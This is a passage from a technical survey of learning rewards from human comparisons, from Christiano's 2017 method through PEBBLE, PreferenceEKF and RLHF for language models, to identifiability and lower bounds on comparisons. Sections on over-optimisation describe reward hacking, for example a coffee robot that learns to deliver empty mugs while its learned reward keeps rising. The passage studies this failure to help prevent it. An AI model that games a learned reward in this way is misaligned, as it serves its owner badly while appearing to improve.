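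The person compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't tell. The program discards the pair if the person can't tell. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two totals into a probability that the person prefers one clip to the other.

Christiano and colleagues changed that formula in one way. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice:

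P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.1 × 0.5

The probability of either answer can then never fall below 5 per cent. Suppose the model gives clip A an advantage of 10 and a contractor presses the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the chance of that answer is about 1 in 22,000, so the training program would distort the reward a good deal to make it more likely. With the allowance for random answers, the chance is about 1 in 20, and the mistake has little effect on the reward.

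To choose questions, the program needs some measure of what the reward model doesn't know. Earlier robots kept a probability for every possible set of weights, which is impractical with thousands of them. Christiano and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of three networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. Where the answers settle the matter, the three networks should agree. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had every network predict the person's choice, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The coffee robot's networks might make these predictions:

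| Clips | Chance that the owner picks the first clip, by network | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery or careful delivery | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.107 |
| Two nearly identical deliveries | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Clean delivery or spill | 98%, 97%, 99% | 0.0001 |

The robot would ask about the fast and careful deliveries. This rule avoids the flaw in volume removal because identical clips score zero. But three networks are a small sample. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to use the expected value of information.

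The policy and the reward model have to train together because the policy's behaviour keeps changing. Early in training, the clips show a robot falling over in various ways, and comparing them gives the reward model little information about good walking. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward models captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

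### What the comparisons taught

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, all of which have a known reward that the program was not allowed to use. They blacked out the on-screen score in the games. They also let runs continue after the robot fell over, because ending them would have revealed that falling was bad. Most answers came from contractors who had read a short description of the task. For comparison, they also generated answers automatically, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

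On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although it was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. The researchers suggest that it gave credit earlier, for movements that usually lead to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer robots that were standing upright.

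The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the program came close to the results of true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong, but it never matched them on Space Invaders or Breakout. On most games, human answers worked about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic answers. With human answers the program failed to pass the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers beat the standard method trained on the true reward. An untrained program rarely overtakes another car by accident, so the true reward gave it little to learn from at first, whereas people gave credit for getting closer.

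Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks. The figures are therefore good evidence that people can train such networks, but only a rough measure of how many answers a task needs.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching them.

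An hour was enough because the clips were short. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 comparisons took about 47 minutes. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, since Akrour's experts had to judge whole runs. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per second of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest length that avoided this.

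They also doubted that asking fewer questions would save much money. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. That reasoning works for contractors judging Pong, but not for a robot's owner, who has to give all the answers personally, or a specialist such as a doctor, whose time is expensive.

Choosing questions by disagreement had uneven effects. Christiano and colleagues reran their tasks with randomly chosen pairs, and on some tasks the random pairs gave better results. They did not establish why. One plausible reason is that networks disagree most about strange behaviour they have rarely seen, which a good policy may never produce.

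### Testing with imperfect answers

By 2021, researchers were using far more answers than this on harder tasks, and nearly all the answers were synthetic. That year, Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published PEBBLE, a widely used method. Before asking anything, the robot practises reaching as many different states as it can, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the robot's past experience, so that the policy can keep learning from it. Even so, PEBBLE needed up to 50,000 synthetic answers to learn some tasks with a robot arm.

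Synthetic answers are usually perfect, unlike people's, so Lee and Smith's group, now including Anca Dragan, built a benchmark called *B-Pref* (2021), in which programs imitate people with different habits. One makes occasional mistakes, and another chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile, or call similar clips equal. A short-sighted one gives earlier steps less weight, multiplying by 0.9 for each step that follows in the clip, so a step ten places before the end counts about a third as much as the last. The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and scores each method by how close its policy comes to one trained on the true reward.

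Both PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano's method worked well when the answers were correct but often did badly when some were wrong. On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, they did better with a teacher who could skip pairs or call them equal than with one who always picked the winner, however small the difference. If two attempts at walking are about equally bad, "equal" is an accurate answer for the reward model to learn from, and it avoids training the model on a difference that hardly matters.

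*B-Pref* also compares ways to choose questions on the four-legged task, with a budget of 2,000 questions. Picking pairs on which three networks disagreed, or pairs whose outcome was hardest for a single network to predict, led to better walking than picking pairs at random. Picking clips that were as different as possible from one another was no better than picking at random and took longer to compute. The disagreement rule drew more answers of "equal" than random choice did, yet the robot still learned more. Across the benchmark as a whole, the effect of such choices varied from task to task, as Christiano and colleagues had seen.

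### Borrowing answers from other tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the number of comparisons needed by starting the reward model with what it had learned from other tasks. Opening a window and opening a drawer, for example, both require the arm to reach a handle, hold it and pull. They argued that reward models should reuse this kind of knowledge because selecting better questions had saved little in practice.

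Their program first trains one reward model on comparisons from ten robot-arm tasks. Training it to do well on all ten at once would produce a compromise, so the program looks for starting weights ψ from which a small adjustment is enough for any of them:

choose ψ to minimise the sum over old tasks i of errorᵢ(ψ − α × gradient of errorᵢ at ψ)

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. When a person starts answering questions about a new task, the model takes a few such steps from ψ. After each batch of answers, it restarts from ψ and adapts again using all the answers so far. A version that continued training from its latest weights did worse.

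Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six new tasks with synthetic answers, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget for each task. The method received 200 answers each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a target area, for which PEBBLE had used 50,000. The robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. On three, half as many answers worked almost as well.

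The saving depends on a large stock of earlier answers. The ten old tasks each had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million. A program could generate these comparisons because the rewards of the old tasks were known. A household robot would need a similar stock from its manufacturer. The old tasks supply prior knowledge, so the new answers need only enough bits to identify which of the familiar kinds of reward applies. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better if the new task is unlike any of the old ones.

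Budgets this small made it practical to use human answers, and one experienced user trained robots on four tasks:

| Task | Answers per policy |
|---|---|
| Moving a point to an unknown goal | 36 |
| Reaching an unknown goal with a jointed arm | 48 |
| Closing a window | 64 |
| Closing a door | 100 |

The user trained four policies for each task in parallel, which took between 22 minutes and about an hour. Pre-training helped on three tasks but hindered learning on the door task. The reward model had learned from the earlier tasks to favour grasping the handle, while PEBBLE's robot made progress by slamming its arm into the door. Three more users trained policies for the reaching task, giving 48 answers per policy. Performance dropped only when fewer than 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

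These sessions also showed that two clips often looked identical to the user when the networks disagreed most about them. The clips may differ by a few degrees at one joint, which is enough to make the networks disagree but too little for a person to see. Synthetic answers had hidden this problem because a program that calculates the true reward answers such questions as easily as any other. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip pairs, counting each skip against the budget, and chose half of the questions for the window and door tasks at random. Bıyık's group had used information gain to address the same problem in linear models.

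They then moved policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm, again using synthetic answers. The arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE, but the researchers' standard for success on this task was 2.5 centimetres.

### Faster answers instead of fewer

Making each answer quicker to give can also save a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which a person compares whole groups of clips. A program arranges the robot's recent clips in a circular chart so that neighbouring clips show similar movements. The person selects two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines across the chart show which clips the person has already compared and where the predictions of an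 ensemble of three reward models differ.

One such judgement produces several training comparisons, which the researchers call preferences. If one group has eight clips and the other five, pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would give 40. Kompatscher and colleagues found that using every pair often left the policy stuck with mediocre behaviour, so their program makes only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, in this case eight.

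They used the screen to teach three new behaviours. Half-Cheetah learned to stand up from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, and a robot called Walker learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes. Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about one every two seconds. Christiano's team had spent up to an hour giving 900 preferences for a single backflip. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because each of the 900 was a separate human judgement, while the 1,032 came from far fewer judgements about groups.

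Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then trained Hopper to move forward, spending 21 minutes answering questions with the group screen and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7 per cent more preferences with the group screen, and 10.8 per cent of these were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for pairs. The resulting policies earned 60.9 per cent more reward on average, but with only ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group screen more efficient and more useful, but also harder to use and more tiring.

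A simulation suggests that much of the gain came from collecting more preferences. Simulated users made 400 judgements on each of six tasks. Comparing pairs gave 400 preferences and exploring groups gave 690 on average, and the policies trained from groups scored 69 per cent higher. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, exploring groups still scored somewhat higher than comparing pairs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. When the program chose the groups by disagreement and the user did no exploring, the policies were significantly worse than those trained from ordinary pairs. The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because they selected groups by their true rewards.

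There is good evidence that groups make answers faster, but only weak evidence that they reduce the number of preferences a reward model needs. For an owner with half an hour to spare, faster answers may be all that matters. They don't help if the robot can show only a few real deliveries a day, because then the number of clips is the limit.

### Sixty questions for a neural network

The rule that chose good questions for linear rewards, information gain, needs many samples of the rewards that are still plausible. An ensemble supplies only three or five, and each additional one means training another network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a cheaper source of samples. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets a network's thousands of weights vary in only 200 directions:

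θ = A·z + θ₀

Here θ is the full list of weights, θ₀ is a starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed table that converts changes in z into changes in the weights. The program finds θ₀ by briefly training the network on eight answers and builds A from the directions in which the weights moved during that training.

It then keeps a bell curve over z, with a mean and a measure of uncertainty, and updates it after every answer with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements:

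new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The factor K grows with the program's uncertainty about the weights that affect this prediction. Suppose the model gives clip A a 60 per cent chance of being picked, and the person picks it. The answer counts as 1, so the mean moves by 0.4 × K. The bell curve already summarises the earlier answers, so the program doesn't have to go through them again. It can also draw 100 plausible networks from the curve with very little computation and use them to calculate the information gain of each possible question.

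Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including running, steering through mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each run used the eight starting answers and the answers to 60 more questions, which the program chose from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The answers were synthetic, and roughly one in ten was wrong. The researchers measured how well the reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other questions. In one set of runs, an ensemble of five networks typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 60 per cent, and five networks drawn from PreferenceEKF gave it about 80 per cent. Across the 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF learned faster than three of the four rival methods and about as fast as the fourth, which needed more than 40 times as much computing time.

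Little of this gain came from choosing the questions. PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of its gain came from learning more from each answer. Choosing questions did clearly help the ordinary ensemble, which started from a lower level. When the researchers switched to recorded answers from a crowd of real people, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is because people in the crowd wanted different things, whereas their method assumes that all the answers come from one person.

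The 68 answers can't be compared directly with the 700 from 2017. Christiano's robots had to learn to walk while the reward model was learning, so people had to judge each new stage of behaviour. PreferenceEKF used existing recordings, many of which already showed competent movement, and a separate program then trained policies on the same recordings. Those policies did as well as ones trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. But the other methods' reward models produced policies about as good, so predicting answers better did not lead to better behaviour here.

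### Comparisons for language models

Developers of language models adopted the same procedure but had people compare two responses to a prompt instead of two clips. They used many more comparisons because one reward has to cover everything users might ask for, from poems to tax questions. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, people ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

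Developers of the strongest current models seldom publish how many comparisons they use. The number also no longer shows how much work people did, because language models now do much of the judging. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used about 270,000 comparisons to train the smallest version of its open model Tülu 3, most of them judged by another language model.

At this scale, even a modest percentage saving avoids many comparisons. *PILAF* (2025) describes a way of generating more useful pairs of responses instead of picking them from an existing pool. For some pairs, one response comes from a version of the model pushed further in the direction of its recent training, and the other from a version pulled back towards the original. The test used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. When training alternated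 with rounds of new comparisons, *PILAF* reduced the annotation and computing needed by over 40 per cent, so fewer than 600 comparisons achieved what otherwise took 1,000. A reward model with eight billion weights supplied all the answers in place of people. The saving could be smaller with human annotators, who tire, disagree with one another and miss differences that a reward model always registers.

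## How accurate the learned reward has to be

PreferenceEKF's reward models predicted answers better than most of the models they were compared with, but the policies trained on them were no better. How much this accuracy matters depends on what the reward is for. Some researchers only need the reward to produce a policy that works well in one setting. Others want a reward that is right everywhere, so that it can train other robots or guide the same robot in another house. The first aim takes fewer questions because many different rewards lead to the same best policy. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier's program found provably best policies while about two thirds of the uncertainty about the rewards remained.

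### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true of multiplying by any other positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a much less obvious change, potential-based shaping, is also harmless. An engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

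new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 10 for setting the mug down and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The engineer assigns a potential of 0 to the kitchen, 5 to the doorway, 10 to the spot beside the desk and 0 to the finished job.

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
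| Doorway to desk | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 |
| Setting the mug down | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

The new reward gives the robot something for getting closer and nothing for delivering, but the return is the same. The old reward gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the new one gives 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.1. The potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. Waiting beside the desk now earns a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, so the robot no longer has the reason to stay there that it had when its owner confused reward with long-term value. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change other than rescaling or shaping can alter the best policy.

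The robot cannot tell some of these rewards apart, however many questions it asks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If every clip shows a complete run from the kitchen, the two rewards in the table predict the same answers. With shorter clips, down to single steps, the robot can tell them apart.

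They also found that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Suppose a spill is worth 0, an on-time delivery 1, and a late delivery either 0.3 or 0.7. A person who never errs ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the robot can't tell whether to take a slow route that is always late or a fast one with an even chance of a spill or an on-time delivery. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the on-time clip over the late one 67 per cent of the time if a late delivery is worth 0.3, and 57 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.7. With enough repetitions, the robot could work out the value from these percentages. But this depends on people's real mistakes following the formula, which is a strong assumption.

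### When knowing the best policy is not enough

Suppose the coffee robot has three routes: A through the hall, B through the living room and C across the patio. The owner prefers A to B and A to C. These two answers settle which route is best, so the robot can stop asking. But if builders then close the hall, the answers don't determine whether the owner prefers B or C. The robot needs a third comparison, or has to guess if the owner is out.

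The difference grows with the number of options. With perfect answers, finding the best of 50 routes takes 49 comparisons, while ranking all 50 takes at least 215 in the worst case.

A change in the environment can do more harm than a missing option. Suppose crossing the kitchen tiles with a full mug ends in a spill one time in ten. The true reward is −10 for a spill and 0 for a clean crossing, which averages −1. A badly wrong reward of +8 for a spill and −2 for a clean crossing also averages −1, so it leads to the same best policy. Then the owner waxes the tiles, and half of all crossings end in a spill. The true average falls to −5 and the wrong one rises to +3, which rewards the robot for seeking out the slippery floor.

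Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the probabilities of the next state differ between the old environment and the new one. A reward that is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment can have any average in the new one. Comparing a clip of a spill with a clip of a clean crossing can rule out such a reward, but demonstrations and advice about the best action can't, because both depend only on averages.

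### Training new policies on old rewards

A policy can behave well even if its reward model is poor, because the two were trained together and the model only had to give useful guidance at each stage. To test whether the finished reward was enough to train a policy by itself, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, learned a reward by Christiano's method, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from a random start. They called it a relearning failure when the new policy earned little true reward.

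In the main experiment, the simulated robot Half-Cheetah learned to run from 2,000 comparisons of randomly chosen clips, with synthetic answers. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of questions, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained for longer, they performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

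The choice of clips probably caused this. After long practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the stages between falling over and running well, which a new policy has to pass through. With less practice, the clips covered the whole range from falling over to running well.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms and rewarded staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one. A single reward network sometimes gave outer squares a higher reward than any inner square, and new policies headed for them. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, because an average is less likely to contain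 a very high reward given by mistake.

McKinney and colleagues report that failures were frequent but give no overall rate. A single rate would mean little, since the results depended heavily on the amount of practice and the number of networks. In another small grid, extra practice did not harm the new policies.

Later tests also had mixed results. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) repeated the exercise with two simulated walking robots. New policies for the two-legged robot usually did slightly worse than the originals. For the four-legged robot, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of answers. New policies did better when the reward model had also learned to predict how the robot moves.

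*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more success with a program that starts from a reward written by a person and learns a correction from comparisons. Each comparison is between a run of the latest policy and a run of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the current reward favours something harmful, the latest policy will tend to do it, and the comparison exposes the error. In simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, again with synthetic answers, new policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually made the insulin policy worse.

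A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one. This fits McKinney's explanation, since a random policy supplies the poor behaviour that was missing from the Half-Cheetah clips.

### Asking only where behaviour would differ

A middle course between finding one good policy and learning a fully accurate reward is to learn the reward only as far as it affects behaviour in the settings that matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) designed a rule for choosing questions with this aim in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their rule replaces information gain, which counts every bit of information about the reward equally.

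Suppose the coffee robot is unsure about two penalties, one for passing the laptop and one for carrying a mug through the bathroom. Each is equally likely to be high or low, which makes four possible rewards. Only the laptop penalty affects the route to the desk. A question about either penalty yields one bit, so the robot can't use information gain to choose which question to ask.

Ellis and colleagues have the designer supply a function f that measures how well two rewards agree. The program then looks for the question after which the remaining rewards will agree best:

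score(question) = Σ P(answer) × average of f(r, r′) after that answer

Here r and r′ are two rewards drawn independently from those still plausible. In the example, let f be 1 if they lead to the same route and 0 if they don't. Before any question, the average of f is 0.5. An answer about the bathroom leaves it at 0.5, and an answer about the laptop raises it to 1, so the robot asks about the laptop. If the robot will soon move to a house where the shortest route runs through the bathroom, the designer can instead measure whether the rewards agree on routes through that house.

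Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed an earlier rule in 2020. It selects the two plausible rewards for which optimising one when the other is correct would lose the most reward, and people then compare the best trajectory for each. This rule finds good behaviour faster than information gain does, but it needs a quick way to compute the best trajectory for any reward. The new rule needs only sample behaviours from the setting where the robot will work. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers, the second checks whether they rank trajectories alike, and the third uses EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and rescaling.

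They tested the rule on three problems in which the questions came from one setting and the reward had to work in another:

- In an abstract problem with 15 features, ten of the features took different values in the new setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions showed one make of arm, and the reward was for another.
- A program learned what counts as good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. It used 11 features, such as reading difficulty and relevance.

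In all three problems, rewards learned with the new rule fitted the new setting better than those learned with information gain, by up to 85 per cent. The answers were synthetic, and about 95 per cent of them were correct. The researchers measured how well the learned rewards agreed with the true ones, but did not train policies on the learned rewards. They left large neural networks to future work because the rule needs many samples of plausible rewards.

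Asking fewer questions is risky if the designer's sample of behaviours leaves out a situation that later arises, because the method will have skipped the questions the robot needed for that situation.

### Correcting mistakes as the tasks change

A robot could also wait to resolve the remaining uncertainty until it matters. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a robot that works for the same person on one task after another. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking a car. The person also has a reward that the robot doesn't know and that applies to every task, such as one for being considerate to other drivers. The robot proposes a policy meant to maximise the sum of the two. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, it counts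 as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

A robot can learn much more about the unknown reward from varied tasks than from a single one. If the task never changes, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever without learning why it was right. When rewards depend only on the state, and both the environment and the task reward can vary, the only error in the unknown reward that never affects the robot's behavior is a constant added to every state. Doubling the unknown reward, for example, would make the robot weigh courtesy twice as heavily against parking.

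The robot keeps track of the possible rewards with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in as many dimensions as there are unknown numbers, and acts on the reward at its centre. Every mistake rules out at least the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the centre. The program then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues proved that

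number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

For ten states, one of which serves as the zero point, d is 9. If the robot may lose up to 0.1 of reward per step on average, it makes at most 861 mistakes. This limit holds even for the worst possible order of tasks, and a robot that meets similar tasks every day should make far fewer. But with any method, the number of mistakes in the worst case grows at least in proportion to d. An adversary can choose tasks that test each unknown number at a point where the robot is as likely to be wrong as right, so with nine numbers the robot makes about 4.5 mistakes each time the uncertainty halves.

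A robot that can design its own tasks can learn all nine numbers to within 0.1 from four demonstrations. Each demonstration is a complete policy, which answers one yes/no question about each of the nine states, so the four count as 36 answers.

The approach spares the person questions about situations that never arise, but the robot has to learn from its mistakes. That is reasonable if the mistake is parking badly, but not if it is giving the wrong dose of insulin, because the proof limits the number of mistakes and assumes the person can tolerate each one. The person must also notice the mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss nobody notices should not count as a mistake, which is hard to accept if the harm shows up later.

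### How optimisation enlarges an error

A reward can also fail on the same task if a program optimises it too hard. The following example, with invented numbers, adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The coffee robot has learned from its owner's answers to avoid spills and delays. Before training, 49 per cent of its deliveries are careful, 49 per cent are hasty, and in 2 per cent the robot brings an empty mug, which is quick and cannot spill. The learned rewards for careful, hasty and empty-mug deliveries are 0.7, 0.3 and 1, and the true rewards are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.

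Training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(learned reward / λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Careful | Hasty | Empty mug | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Mild (λ = 0.3) | 73% | 19% | 8% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Strong (λ = 0.1) | 54% | 1% | 45% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
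| Very strong (λ = 0.05) | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.98 | 0.05 |

At first the robot improves, because the learned reward is right about the two common behaviours. Then the rare behaviour takes over. The learned reward rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would think the robot was steadily improving.

The size of an error matters less than which behaviours it favours. Adding 0.5 to all three learned rewards would leave every percentage in the table unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about constant errors and adds that an imperfect reward does not always produce a rise followed by a fall.

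That pattern is common in language models, though. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for learned reward models in 2023. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in models trained on scores from written marking criteria. In a test on medical questions, the score on a separate, harder benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72 per cent. Since these training scores did not come from comparisons, the problem isn't limited to rewards learned that way.

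Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the number of comparisons affects the peak. A reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people and supplied between 600 and 300,000 answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. A language model then wrote up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and the small model picked the best. Choosing from more responses is a stronger form of optimisation. Apart from constants, their theory gives

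largest gain in true reward ≈ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln M})

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its original behaviour. Picking the best of N responses gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for 8,192 responses. Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation does not increase the true reward and may reduce it.

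Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. The formula therefore predicts that 500 times as many answers allow about twice as much optimisation and raise the largest gain by only 40 per cent. The measurements fitted the formula closely. For the smallest reward models, it explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when about a third of the answers were wrong. However, the program chose its pairs without using earlier answers, and better questions might give a higher peak reward for the same number of answers.

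### When to stop asking

A robot that will do one job in one place can stop asking questions when all the plausible rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour there. If it will also work elsewhere, or if its reward will be used to train other robots, the test has to cover those settings too. Good behaviour by the original policy is weak evidence that the reward is ready to reuse. Training a new policy on the reward is a better check, and the owner only has to judge the result.

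The timing of the questions matters as well as their number. Before training, only about 4 per cent of random pairs of deliveries would show exactly one empty mug. After strong optimisation, about half would, and one answer about such a pair would reveal the error. So a robot that asks all its questions before training will probably miss the mistakes that training makes more common. It does better to save some for later, as Christiano's and Hatgis-Kessell's methods do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining on fresh human answers slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

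When the owner has no more time for questions, the remaining safeguard is to optimise less. In the coffee example, stopping at mild optimisation gives a true reward of 0.73 without further answers from the owner. Knowing where to stop is hard, because a robot with a real owner can't look up the true reward, which is how Aouad and colleagues found their peaks.

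## Proofs of how many comparisons a full reward needs, from 2011 to 2026

A reward that has to work in every setting must predict all of a person's preferences, including those about situations the robot has not met. Experiments show how many comparisons one method takes to learn such a reward, but they can't rule out a method that needs fewer. From 2011, researchers proved minimum numbers of comparisons that apply to every method. For tasks built from 50 options, these minimums range from 20 comparisons to more than 150 million, depending on what the robot knows about the goal in advance.

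### Sorting 50 options

Suppose the coffee robot can set the mug down in any of 50 places on the desk and must learn how its owner ranks them. The owner never makes a mistake and never calls two places equal. There are 50! = 50 × 49 × … × 1 possible rankings, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. After k comparisons, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Each ranking must produce a different sequence for the robot to tell them all apart, so 2ᵏ must be at least 50!. Since log₂(50!) is about 214.2, any method needs at least 215 comparisons in the worst case.

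A simple method comes close to this. The robot builds a ranked list by adding one place at a time. It compares each new place with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where the new place belongs, and so on. Adding the fiftieth place takes at most six comparisons, and ranking all fifty takes at most 237.

If all rankings are equally likely, a robot needs at least 214.2 comparisons on average, so good luck saves few comparisons. It can do much better only if it knows beforehand that most rankings are impossible or unlikely.

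### Preferences that follow a map

If the owner has a favourite spot on the desk and prefers whichever place is closer to it, most rankings of the 50 places are impossible. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies this kind of preference. The robot knows where the places are but not where the favourite spot is. For any two places, it can draw the line halfway between them, and the owner's answer shows which side of the line the spot is on.

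Fifty places make 1,225 pairs and therefore 1,225 lines, which cut the plane of the desk into regions. All the spots within a region give the same ranking, and each region gives a different one, so there are as many possible rankings as regions. If no two lines were parallel and no three met at a point, 1,225 lines would make 750,926 regions. But the three lines for any three places do meet, at the point equally far from all three, and each such meeting removes one region. There are 19,600 sets of three places, which leaves 731,326 regions. Telling them apart takes at least 20 comparisons, instead of 215.

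The same argument works in any number of dimensions d. Jamieson and Nowak proved that the number of rankings of n items grows in proportion to n²ᵈ, so the minimum number of comparisons is on the order of 2d·log₂ n. For 50 items in two dimensions, this gives about 23. The exact count is 20, and the formula gives more because it leaves out a constant that would here divide the number of rankings by 8.

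The dimensions don't have to be physical. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an optician, who finds the right prescription among millions by asking whether each new lens is better or worse. A few questions are enough because the optician knows how the prescriptions relate to one another. The model also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

A robot can't always learn the ranking with the minimum number of questions. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of 50 places produce a region with 49 sides. Crossing any one side changes the answer to only one comparison, so if the owner's favourite spot lies in that region, the robot must ask all 49 comparisons to be sure of the ranking. In the worst case, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of places, n.

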